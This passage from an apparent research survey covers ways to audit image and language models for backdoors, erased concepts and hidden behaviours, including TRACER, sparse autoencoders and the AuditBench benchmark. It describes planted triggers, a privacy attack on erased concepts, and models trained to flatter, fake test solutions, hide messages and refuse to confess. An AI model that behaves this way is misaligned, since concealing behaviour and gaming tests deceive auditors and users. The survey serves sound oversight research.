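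Comparing the pictures that the two versions of a model generate works far less well than TRACER. The researchers generated pictures of all 1,000 objects with both versions and ranked the objects by how much less recognisable they had become. When an editor had erased five objects, the top five in this ranking included 16% of them for ESD, 37% for UCE, 39% for SPEED and 52% for a method called ScaPre. TRACER found all of them in each case. Erasure also damages concepts that the editor wanted to keep, so a bad picture of a chapel may only mean that the editor erased churches. This damage affects the weights too, so TRACER rescores the remaining candidates after each pick. Without that step, it found only 56% of the objects that ESD had erased.

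These comparisons used 50 edited models per setting. A perfect score on 50 models is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, so small differences between erasure methods may be due to chance. ESD with five objects, for example, scored 94% in the main test and 100% in a later one.

A bigger limitation is that every model tested had something erased, and TRACER's stopping rule always returns at least one concept. If somebody had only fine-tuned the model on pictures of their dog, TRACER would still return a concept, and the tests don't show how an auditor would recognise this as a false alarm. TRACER would also have to give a wrong answer if the erased concept was missing from the list.

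The researchers present TRACER as an attack. In their motivating example, a company erases a few people from its model to protect their privacy, and an attacker uses the weights to find out who those people are. The researchers haven't tested this case. They left faces out of the evaluation because the erasure methods they tried on faces also damaged unrelated pictures.

### Could the same subtraction reveal an implant?

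EvilEdit is the most promising candidate, because it edits the same key and value matrices as UCE. Subtracting the original matrices from the edited ones should reveal a large change for "beautiful cat", if that phrase is on the list. An extension of TRACER avoids listing every two-word phrase. It scores single words, keeps the eight highest-scoring, and adds every word in the vocabulary before and after each of them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this produces 160,000 phrases instead of 100 million.

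The extension could still miss this trigger if neither "beautiful" nor "cat" reaches the top eight by itself, because the search would then never try the phrase. The auditor could add invisible characters to the list for BadT2I, but no list of words would reveal IBA's sentence structure.

Some methods work without a list. *DriftScope* (Laria et al., 2026) compares two versions of a diffusion model by optimising a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that don't have to match real words. It then attributes the differences between the models to individual tokens, without using real data or the models' internals. DriftScope and AMDET, which searches for a trigger in a text encoder, are both closer to blind discovery than PAIA or TRACER. But the biggest difference between two models may not be the one somebody planted.

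In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2025), Wu, Zhang and Wu try to recover the pictures that somebody used for fine-tuning. They treat the fine-tuned model's distribution p′ as a blend of the base model's distribution p and that of the training pictures, q:

p′(x) ∝ p(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ

Taking logarithms and gradients, as in the derivation of ESD, and solving for q gives a noise prediction that points towards the training pictures:

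ε̂_q = ε̂_new + w · (ε̂_new − ε̂_base), with w = (1 − λ)/λ

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, with the base model in place of the empty prompt. If the base model predicts 0.3, the fine-tuned model predicts 0.4 and λ is 0.25, then w = 3 and the result is 0.7. The sampler moves further in the direction that fine-tuning moved the model. Wu and colleagues then clustered the generated images to pick out the most likely training pictures, and recovered about 20% of the training pictures in most cases.

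An auditor could use this to see what a suspicious LoRA was trained on, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. It would not help with EvilEdit, which edits the weights directly and so has no training pictures to recover.

### When an auditor has the original

PAIA, TRACER, DriftScope and the extraction method all need the model from before the change, just as AMDET needs a clean text encoder.

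With a LoRA, such as the one that carries VillanDiffusion's implant, the original model is usually easy to get because the popular base models are public. A complete model is harder to trace to its original, since the uploader may not name the base or may have merged several community models. Subtracting the wrong original would reveal differences unrelated to any implant.

Subtracting the original model's weights from the changed model's can reveal that the auditor may have the wrong original. PAIA's developers used LoRAs of rank 64, which can change a matrix in at most 64 independent directions. A key matrix in Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 768 input directions. If the difference spans all 768, beyond what rounding would explain, then either somebody trained the whole matrix or the auditor has the wrong original.

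Outside auditors of a commercial model often can't get the weights of either version, although the company's own staff can. Sometimes no clean original exists because somebody planted the association during the first training run. If the public base model already contains the implant, it cancels out in the subtraction and doesn't show up in the comparison.

Even with the right original, an auditor has to separate planted changes from innocent ones. TRACER's test models differed from their originals only by the erasure. A downloaded model may also have been trained for a long time on something like anime, and the changes from that training could hide a small edit. Researchers could measure this by planting an EvilEdit trigger, fine-tuning the model on ordinary pictures for longer and longer, and checking at each stage where TRACER ranks the trigger phrase.

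## Sparse autoencoders: searching without a named concept

PAIA needs pictures of the concept it checks for, and TRACER needs a list that contains the right answer, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. Researchers train it on a model's activations, the numbers that the layers compute during a run, and it learns recurring patterns in them, called features. People or programs then work out what each feature represents. In principle, an auditor could read through the features of someone else's model and find one that doesn't belong, without having suspected anything beforehand.

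### Learning the features

Let x be the activation vector at one image location in one layer. The SAE turns it into a much longer vector z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, use this version:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of at most k directions plus a fixed offset b. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small. Other SAEs drop the limit of k and penalise large entries instead. The training loss in *CASL* (2026) is

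‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose x is (1.2, 1.6), b is zero, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly from the first two, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with strength 2. The penalty is 2.8λ in the first case and 2λ in the second, so training favours the single feature. If the layer uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) for dogs, the SAE has one feature for dogs. SAEs have more features than the activation has entries because a layer probably represents many more concepts than its activation has entries.

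In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can make a picture in one to four steps. They ran it on 1.5 million captions and recorded what four of its transformer blocks added at each of 256 image locations, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Their best SAEs had 5,120 features, of which 160 were active at a time.

### Naming features and switching them on

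A new feature has only a number. It is commonly labelled by collecting the pictures in which it was most active and asking a language model what they have in common. Tinaz and colleagues avoid this because language models make mistakes about counts and positions, the answer depends on the wording of the question, and the cost limits the number of pictures. Instead, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used vision programs to name and outline the objects. A feature gets an object's name if the area where the feature is active and the object's outline have an intersection over union above 0.5. This works at scale, but it can name only things that appear in those pictures and that the vision programs recognise.

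A label is only a correlation. To find out whether a feature affects the picture, researchers add its direction to the activations, or subtract it, while the model is running:

Δ′ᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ f

Here Δᵢⱼ is what the block normally adds at location (i, j), f is the feature's direction, and Aᵢⱼ is the chosen strength, which is negative to remove the feature. In ordinary SDXL, which uses classifier-free guidance, Surkov and colleagues add the feature to the run with the prompt and subtract it from the run without the prompt. Adding it to both works poorly because guidance amplifies the difference between the two runs, and the same change to both mostly cancels out.

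They also measured these effects by running pairs of prompts from the same noise, such as one for a pig with big eyes and one for a bunny with big eyes. They took the features that differed most between the two runs and moved them from the first run to the second. A good edit brings the second picture closer to the first prompt and changes little else. For eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features gave a better trade-off between these goals than single neurons or raw activations. The exception was deleting an object, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

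### Layout first, style later

Surkov and colleagues tried features by hand and concluded that SDXL Turbo's blocks have different jobs. One block on the way down the U-Net sets the composition, one on the way up adds details, and the next fills in colour, texture and style. The role of the middle block is unclear. Their measurements support the roles of the two blocks on the way up, but features from the composition block were rarely selected, which surprised the researchers. The test design may explain this, because the selection favours features that differ between the two runs in a pair. Both runs start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt, so their compositions should differ little.

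In a model that takes many steps, a similar order appears over time. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Using only features from the first step, before the model had updated the noise even once, they predicted where each object in the prompt would end up. The model's own estimate of the final picture shows nothing recognisable at that point. The predicted areas had an average intersection over union of about 26% with the real ones, which is a rough match. (In the DAAM experiments, which used other pictures, a mask over the whole image scored 20.4%.)

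Early in the run, Tinaz and colleagues could also place a bee, a book or a dog in a chosen quarter of the picture. By the middle of the run this no longer worked, but they could change the style without moving anything. Near the end they could change only fine texture. A trigger that replaces the whole picture should therefore affect features from the first steps, while a trigger that changes the style may be easier to see in later steps.

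The layer matters too. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) gave Stable Diffusion v1.5 real photographs and an empty prompt, trained SAEs on several layers, and checked whether the ten photographs that most activated a feature showed the same kind of thing. For cat and dog breeds, the most consistent features came from a layer in the second half of the U-Net. For a collection of very different objects, such as ships and elephants, they came from the bottleneck, where the resolution is lowest. Nearly clean images worked best for the breeds, and noisier ones for the mixed objects.

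The consistency score is crude because it is the standard deviation of the class numbers, so a feature that mixes classes 3 and 4 scores better than one that mixes classes 3 and 90, whatever the pictures look like. But classifiers trained on the same activations support the same conclusion about the breeds, with 88.6% accuracy using the later layer and 70.0% using the bottleneck. In DiT, a diffusion transformer, the middle blocks did best, and the features depended less on position in the picture.

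An auditor who trains one SAE on one layer at one step could therefore miss a feature that is obvious at another layer or step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) partly addresses this by jointly encoding a location's activations across the whole run.

### Restoring an erased concept

The most detailed audit with SAEs still starts from a named concept. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* presents SAE-Audit, which tests whether adding the right features to a model's activations lets it draw an erased concept again, without changing the prompt or the weights.

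The researchers used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 13 concepts: four objects, four painters, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. They paired each concept with six erasure methods (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, SPEED, MACE and SDErasure), for a total of 78 combinations. They excluded 11 because the edited model still generated the concept so often that too few cases were left to test, and followed the same steps for each of the other 67.

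1. Write 20 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on a busy pavement, and run the original and the edited model on them with ten noise seeds.
2. Pick the three U-Net blocks, out of 38, that respond most to the concept in the original model.
3. Train an SAE on each block using only the original model's activations, and encode both models with it.
4. In each block, pick ten features that respond to the concept in the original model and respond much less after the erasure.
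5. Add those features to the edited model at every location and step, in the proportions they had in the original model, and count how often a detector finds the concept in scenes that the earlier steps did not use.

The score for choosing features in step 4 is

V = A(1 − R)

A is the feature's average difference between cat and dog prompts in the original model, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. R is the share of the difference that remains after the erasure, limited to between 0 and 1. If a feature is 2.0 higher for cats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then A = 4. If the difference shrinks to 0.2 in the edited model, R = 0.1 and V = 3.6. If it shrinks only to 1.8, R = 0.9 and V = 0.4.

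For step 2, the researchers ranked the blocks in two ways and ran the whole audit with each. One ranking divides a block's average response to the concept by how much the response varies, and the other divides it by the size of the block's ordinary activations. They counted a concept as recovered if the detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often after adding the selected features than after adding randomly chosen features of matching strength, and the difference was significant in a paired statistical test. The audit recovered 22 of the 67 combinations with the first ranking and 37 with the second.

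The table shows how often the detector found the concept with the second ranking. Every direction had the same overall size.

| What the researchers added | Objects | Painters | Characters and logos | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by SAE-Audit | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |
| Features chosen by a rule adapted from SAeUron, an SAE erasure method | 62% | 22% | 20% | 21% |
| Average activation difference, without an SAE | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% |
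| Features for a different concept | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Random features | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

The last two rows are good evidence that the choice of features matters, because an equally large disturbance in another direction rarely restored anything. In another control, which used the first ranking, the researchers added features whose response had survived the erasure. The detector found the concept in 4% of the resulting pictures, compared with 22% when they added features that the erasure had weakened. For painters, though, the plain average difference worked better than the SAE.

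### How much of the cat came back?

The researchers call these results exploratory because they had seen some test results before they settled the method, and because both rankings used the same test scenes. They therefore rebuilt the probe for one case, cats erased with UCE, fixed every setting in advance and made 48 pictures of new scenes. The detector found a cat in seven of these pictures, and in none of those made with random features. The earlier test of the same case had given 76%. The new test was harder because it kept scenes that the original model also struggled with (the detector found a cat in only 21 of that model's 48 pictures). Even so, the gain of 15 percentage points is below the researchers' own threshold for recovery.

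People recognised cats more often than the detector did. Three raters looked at 20 pictures of each kind and recognised a cat in 12 with the chosen features and two with random features. In ten of the 12, the rest of the scene also matched the prompt. A small test on FLUX.1-schnell was much less convincing, with 11 detections in 48 pictures for the chosen features, eight for random ones and six with nothing added.

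The detectors sometimes counted fragments as successful recoveries. Some "cats" were only fur filling the frame, and recovered bicycles could displace the person in the prompt. Recovered pictures in the style of Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots, were also doubtful. The detector recognised Seurat in 94% of those recovered after erasure with ESD-x, but in 19% when the researchers added "a pointillist painting" as another possible answer. The same change lowered the figure for the original model's Seurat pictures only from 88% to 75%.

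A harder problem is that the added direction comes from the original model and contains information about cats. In a trial with an earlier version of the probe, the researchers added the cat features while the edited model was drawing dogs. A cat appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with two without the features. The probe therefore doesn't measure how much information about cats remains in the edited model, as the researchers acknowledge. The result does suggest that the rest of the network can still turn such a direction into a picture of a cat. This would be unsurprising for five of the six methods, which changed only cross-attention layers. Like the input searches for erased concepts, the probe lacks a control model that never learned the concept.

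SAE-Audit needs the concept's name and the original model. It therefore addresses the third audit question, which is about a named concept, but not blind discovery, where the auditor has no concept to name. The paper also cites Cassano and colleagues, who found that SAE features can detect concepts but that steering with them directly can damage the picture.

### Somebody has to notice

Without a named concept to look for, an auditor has to search all of an SAE's features. Surkov and colleagues' four SAEs have 20,480 features in total. At one minute each, reading them all would take about 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Labels can shorten the search, but a planted target may have a label that looks harmless. A clean model also needs features for faces and red hair, so finding them would not show that someone had planted a picture of Rick Astley.

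The implant may also be in a component the SAE wasn't trained on. Rickrolling modifies the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged, so an SAE trained on ordinary runs of the U-Net would learn much the same features as it would from a clean model. The auditor would have to train another SAE on the text encoder as well.

Comparing the suspect model with a clean one would narrow the search. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) does this for language models by picking the SAE features that differ most between the two. But it compares the models on prompts that contain the trigger, which an auditor in a blind search doesn't know.

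### Triggers too rare to learn

An SAE trained on ordinary prompts may have no feature for the trigger. Training lowers the average error, so a feature that is rarely useful contributes little. If a dog feature lowers the squared error by 0.1 on prompts with a dog, and one prompt in 100 has a dog, the feature lowers the average error by 0.001. A trigger feature might lower the error by 1 on prompts with the trigger, but if only one prompt in a million has it, the average error falls by 0.000001. An SAE with a limited number of features will learn the dog feature rather than the trigger feature. If the trigger is an invisible character that never occurs in the training prompts, a feature for it would not reduce the training error at all. Adding triggered prompts to the training data would solve this, but that requires already knowing the trigger.

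Two literature searches found no test of an SAE on a backdoored diffusion model. The closest evidence comes from language models. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless planted triggers. Three made-up Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German. The researchers trained SAEs on the eight-billion-parameter version and varied how much of the training data contained triggers. The table gives the best single feature's F1 score for telling triggered prompts from others.

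| Share of SAE training data with triggers | French, layer 15 | French, layer 26 | German, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| About 0.02% | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| None | 82% | 17% | 91% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to a blind audit, and its layer 15 scores are surprisingly high, but Antoun and colleagues trained many SAEs and used triggered prompts to pick out the best feature. The scores show only that a useful feature existed, which doesn't mean a blind auditor could find it among thousands. The typical SAE could also do much worse than the best one. For French at layer 15, the median F1 across SAEs was 100% with 1% triggered data but only 32% with 0.02%. TrojAI's researchers looked for a feature tied to the trigger word "playfully" without success.

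Some SAEs trained on data without a trigger also lost its signal. Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations at layer 15 with the SAE's reconstruction and gave the model triggered prompts. In the runs they describe, the model switched to French only 16% of the time and never to German. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, apparently contained the part of the activation that carried the trigger's effect. An auditor might therefore learn more from unusually large reconstruction errors than from the features, but would still need a prompt that contains the trigger.

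Finding a feature that detects the trigger does not guarantee control over the behaviour. In one SAE trained on attention outputs, a feature identified the French trigger perfectly, but switching off the selected features did not reduce the rate of French. Switching off selected features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, cut the rate from 82% to 3%.

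## AuditBench: language models with hidden behaviours

The trigger phrases in the Gaperon models have one fixed effect, a switch to another language. An auditor would worry more about a tendency that affects many different conversations, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 such tendencies in language models and measured how often an AI agent identified them with various tools. As in the image experiments, the investigator had to find an answer that the researchers already knew.

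### Fourteen behaviours, four kinds of training

The models in the main tests all start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Compliments the user in every conversation |
| Emotional bond | Tries to make the user attached to it |
| Self-promotion | Slants summaries in its own favour |
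| Increasing pep | Becomes far more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on |
| Defending objects | Grows more and more protective of the dignity of lifeless things |
| Deferring to users | Agrees with users who are wrong |
| Animal welfare | Holds back information that might help someone harm animals |
| Contextual optimism | Gives researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise, and treats others normally |
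| Opposition to AI regulation | Casts doubt on particular AI laws |
| Secret loyalty | Leans towards Russia's interests when discussing policy |
| Invented citations | Makes up sources on AI safety |
| Hardcoded tests | Fakes solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test answers |
| Reward flaws | Builds exploitable flaws into reward functions, which score an AI system during training |
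| Data poisoning | Hides messages about AI welfare in text that seems meant for training another model |

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 6,000 example conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. They trained the other set on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which researchers observe the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. These documents only describe the behaviour, but a model trained on them starts to show it when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

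Many of the models, especially the document-trained ones, would state their behaviour when asked. To make the audit harder, Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to confess. An automated attacker drew out confessions by asking pointed questions and sometimes supplying the opening words of the answer. Another model then rewrote each confession so that it didn't reveal the behaviour. The weaker form of this training taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers, and the stronger form also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of anti-confession training gives 56 models.

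In the first version of the stronger training, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs mistakenly presented a user's message as the reply the assistant should give. As a result, some models finished their own message and then wrote the user's next one. The worst-affected model did this in 66.3% of its replies to a set of test prompts. After Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the data and retrained the models, that model's rate fell to 0.6%. They also repeated their experiments, and the figures below come from the corrected models.

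### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, running as an agent. It questions the model and tries to identify the planted behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to make ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

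This is close to blind discovery, but the agent knows that there is something to find and can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An agent that always included flattery among its guesses would be right about four of the 56 models without talking to any of them. The benchmark also has no clean models, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

The agent can always chat with the model and write its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also gets one extra tool. Four of these need only black-box access:

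- Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's.
- Text completion gives the model a piece of plain text to continue, with no conversation around it.
- Petri is an automated auditor that tries 106 ready-made scenarios. The agent can read summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations.

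Prefilling, user sampling and text completion also come in a "scaffolded" version. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all, and returns the results to the agent in one batch.

Five tools need white-box access. One lists the sparse autoencoder features that are most active when the model answers 50 general questions. The logit lens converts activations from partway through the network directly into words, which gives a rough view of what the model is about to write. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to describe activations in plain language.

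The last two white-box tools steer the model by adding a direction to its activations while it replies. One adds an honesty direction, which is the difference between the activations for an honest reply and a dishonest one. The other adds the difference between the activations for replies whose opening words invite a confession and those for replies that open normally. The agent sees the steered and unsteered replies side by side.

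### What the agent found

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

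Ordinary chat was enough to find behaviours that appear in almost any reply, such as flattery. The three best tools were all black-box, and they helped only in their scaffolded versions.

White-box tools helped with one of the four kinds of model. On document-trained models with the weaker anti-confession training, the five tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On conversation-trained models with the same anti-confession training, the rate was about 34% either way. On models with the stronger training, the white-box tools lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points. These figures imply an overall average of about 35% for the white-box tools, practically the same as for chat. Of the white-box tools, activation oracles and the confession-based steering did best. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

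The anti-confession training used questions and prefilled openings, which are both black-box attacks, and nobody trained the models to resist tools that read activations. This should have given white-box tools an advantage, but they had none, which makes the result worse for them. However, the result covers only five tools. The winning teams in the image-classifier competition compared a suspect model with a clean one, and none of these five tools let the agent do that.

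Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker anti-confession training and in 82.6% on those with the stronger. Each of these groups makes up a quarter of the models, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool suits the format of the training documents. A model that continues plain text can reproduce something like those documents, which describe the behaviour explicitly. If a tendency arose by accident, the training data would probably contain no such descriptions to recover.

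The hardest models were the conversation-trained ones with the stronger anti-confession training. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on these models, compared with 51.3% on the easiest kind. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. With only 14 models of each kind, a difference that small could easily be chance.

Some tools made a large difference to a single behaviour. The agent rarely found contextual optimism through chat, because the model behaves normally unless the user is from Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the weaker anti-confession training. In this method the model writes the user's messages, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic,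 which revealed the trigger to the agent.

The best example of the sparse autoencoder helping is a document-trained model that opposes AI regulation. The agent found this opposition in one of 16 runs by chatting, and in eight when it could see the active features, which included AI governance and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop the tools, including the filter that selects which features the agent sees, so the example may overstate how much the autoencoder helps.

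### When evidence doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on fixed inputs, then gave a language model the right answer and asked it to judge whether the tool's output pointed to that answer. Some tools produced useful evidence in this test but didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

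One problem is that the agent doesn't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never called the tool. On document-trained models whose behaviour the scaffolded version reliably revealed, the agent found the behaviour in only about 15% of runs with the plain version. It also often used tools badly. With prefilling, for example, it tended to supply openings the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the helper model takes over this part of the work.

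Another reason is that a noisy tool can distract the agent. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults. Petri's scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which none of the 14 behaviours involves. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of these runs its questions were about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With Petri, the agent found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but its successes on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

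The third reason is that it is easier to recognise evidence for a known answer than to think of the answer. For a model that hardcodes test answers, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for faked solutions. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. People made similar mistakes with the style triggers in the trojan survey.

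Part of this gap presumably depends on how capable Claude Haiku 4.5 is. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. A stronger agent should find it easier to use tools often and ignore false leads, but it would still have to think of the right hypothesis.

### Fine-tuning can leave readable traces

A much more encouraging result for white-box methods comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared fine-tuned language models with their originals on text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of web text and, for each of the first five token positions, computed the average difference between the activations in the middle layer:

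δ̄ⱼ = average of (h_new,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

Here h_new,ⱼ and h_original,ⱼ are the two models' activations at position j. This average often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, although it should be close to zero if fine-tuning changed the model only when that subject came up. Minder and colleagues converted the differences into words, and between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also added the differences to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. When a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking cakes.

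They then gave this information to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained on. After sending five prompts of its own, the agent named the broad subject for 91% of the models. The best agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent gave a largely complete description for only 30% of the models, and the second for 1%. Naming the subject is only part of an audit, because an agent that learned that a model's training was about AI regulation would still have to find out that the model opposes it.

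Minder and colleagues think that the traces are a form of overfitting. If all 40,000 training documents are about cakes, the model can lower its training loss by shifting its activations in the same direction for every input, which makes cake-related words a little more likely everywhere. Training doesn't penalise this, because the data contain no other subjects.

They tested the idea by removing the shift. For a direction δ̄, they replaced the new model's activation with

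P·h_original + (I − P)·h_new, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

This takes the activation's component along δ̄ from the original model and the rest from the new one. For example, if δ̄ is (1, 0), the original activation is (0.2, 0.5) and the new one is (0.9, 0.6), the result is (0.2, 0.6). Without the shift, all three models tested predicted their fine-tuning data less well. Two of them predicted ordinary web text better, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third predicted web text slightly less well, but replacing other directions in that model had a similar effect.

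This explanation also suggests why planted behaviours could be easier to find than natural ones. If one training example in 10,000 happens to reward flattery, a constant shift towards flattery would make the model worse at the other 9,999. So the model has to learn a narrower change, which should leave less of a trace on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad, chat-style training. When they mixed the false-fact documents with an equal amount of web text, their agent could no longer reliably name the subject. One small model also learned the false facts less well when they diluted its training data.

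AuditBench trained some models on documents that were all about one behaviour, and others on example conversations, half of which were ordinary. This may be one reason why the document-trained models were easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the traces that training leaves as a limitation of their benchmark. These traces could make AuditBench easier than a real audit. It could also be harder in another respect, because a natural fault may come without any training against confession, and an auditor might discover it just by asking.

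An auditor with both versions of a model can also compare their outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) finds that a language model shown both sets of outputs describes the differences about as accurately as a method based on sparse autoencoders. But the language model missed a planted assumption about gender that hardly affected the outputs and that access to the audited model's internals might have revealed. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two versions give to possible next words on a fixed set of texts, an approach between comparing outputs and examining internals.

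### The same behaviour, planted differently

Researchers deliberately plant faults in some models to study them, and call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists use to study disease. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how much an audit's result depends on how the model organism is made. They planted three harmless quirks (false baking facts, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines) in small models with about one billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so the resulting models showed a given quirk about equally often.

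The tools' success still varied widely with the training method, and the best method for one quirk was often not the best for another. In their most realistic method, Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into the data from one stage of the model's original training. An activation oracle led to the right answer for these models 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models. The average was also low, at 16.3%, for fresh models trained to imitate the replies of models that already had a quirk, possibly because a fresh model learns from ordinary-looking replies and doesn't pick up the odd style of the data used to train the first model.

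These results support the view that common ways of planting a behaviour make it unusually easy to find, but not that mixing in unrelated data reliably fixes this. In eight comparisons, adding an equal amount of such data made the oracle clearly less accurate in two, clearly more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The other tools generally did better when they could compare the model with a reference version, which developers of a new frontier model may not have.

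Training can also damage a model in ways that make an audit misleadingly easy or hard. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) planted medical biases in a Llama model, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions. All three of its white-box tools helped the auditor find the race bias, but honesty steering made the auditor worse at finding an age bias. Among the models with the race bias, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge gave clearer evidence of it, both in their written reasoning and in a tool similar to the logit lens. Among the models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of their general chat ability gave less evidence of it in that tool.

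Almost none of these medical models had the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues found, even when trained without any unrelated data. These models were trained to give only the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Narrow training evidently doesn't always leave a readable trace.

Even so, a tool's failure on an artificial test is informative, as it was with trojans in image classifiers. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which models follow planted yes-or-no decision rules, makes the same argument for its negative results.

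### Later results

The highest published success rate on AuditBench comes from a tool that makes the suspect model describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama to have known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA that makes any of these copies state its behaviour when attached. The LoRA also works on models it wasn't trained with. With the LoRA attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models gave at least one correct description of their behaviour. The investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs when it could use the LoRA.

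Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. Those figures seem to predate the benchmark's correction, and the best black-box tool now scores 58.0%, so the adapter's real lead may be small. The adapter also raises many false alarms, which AuditBench doesn't penalise. When attached to the original Llama, it often reported behaviours from its own training set that the model didn't have. In a test on models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of its answers mentioned this, compared with 15.8% of its answers about comparable models without that behaviour. On a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, it named 16 of 52 planted behaviours but never the aim that connected them.

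*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, November 2026) makes more use of the same set of training models by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and training the adapter to describe both behaviours. On smaller versions of the AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of correct self-descriptions by 4.7 percentage points, to about 20%. The gain was only 0.36 points on document-trained models with the stronger anti-confession training, where the rate was already lowest. The investigator agent, by contrast, had the most trouble with conversation-trained Llama models, so which models are hardest seems to depend on the tool, although the different base model may also contribute.

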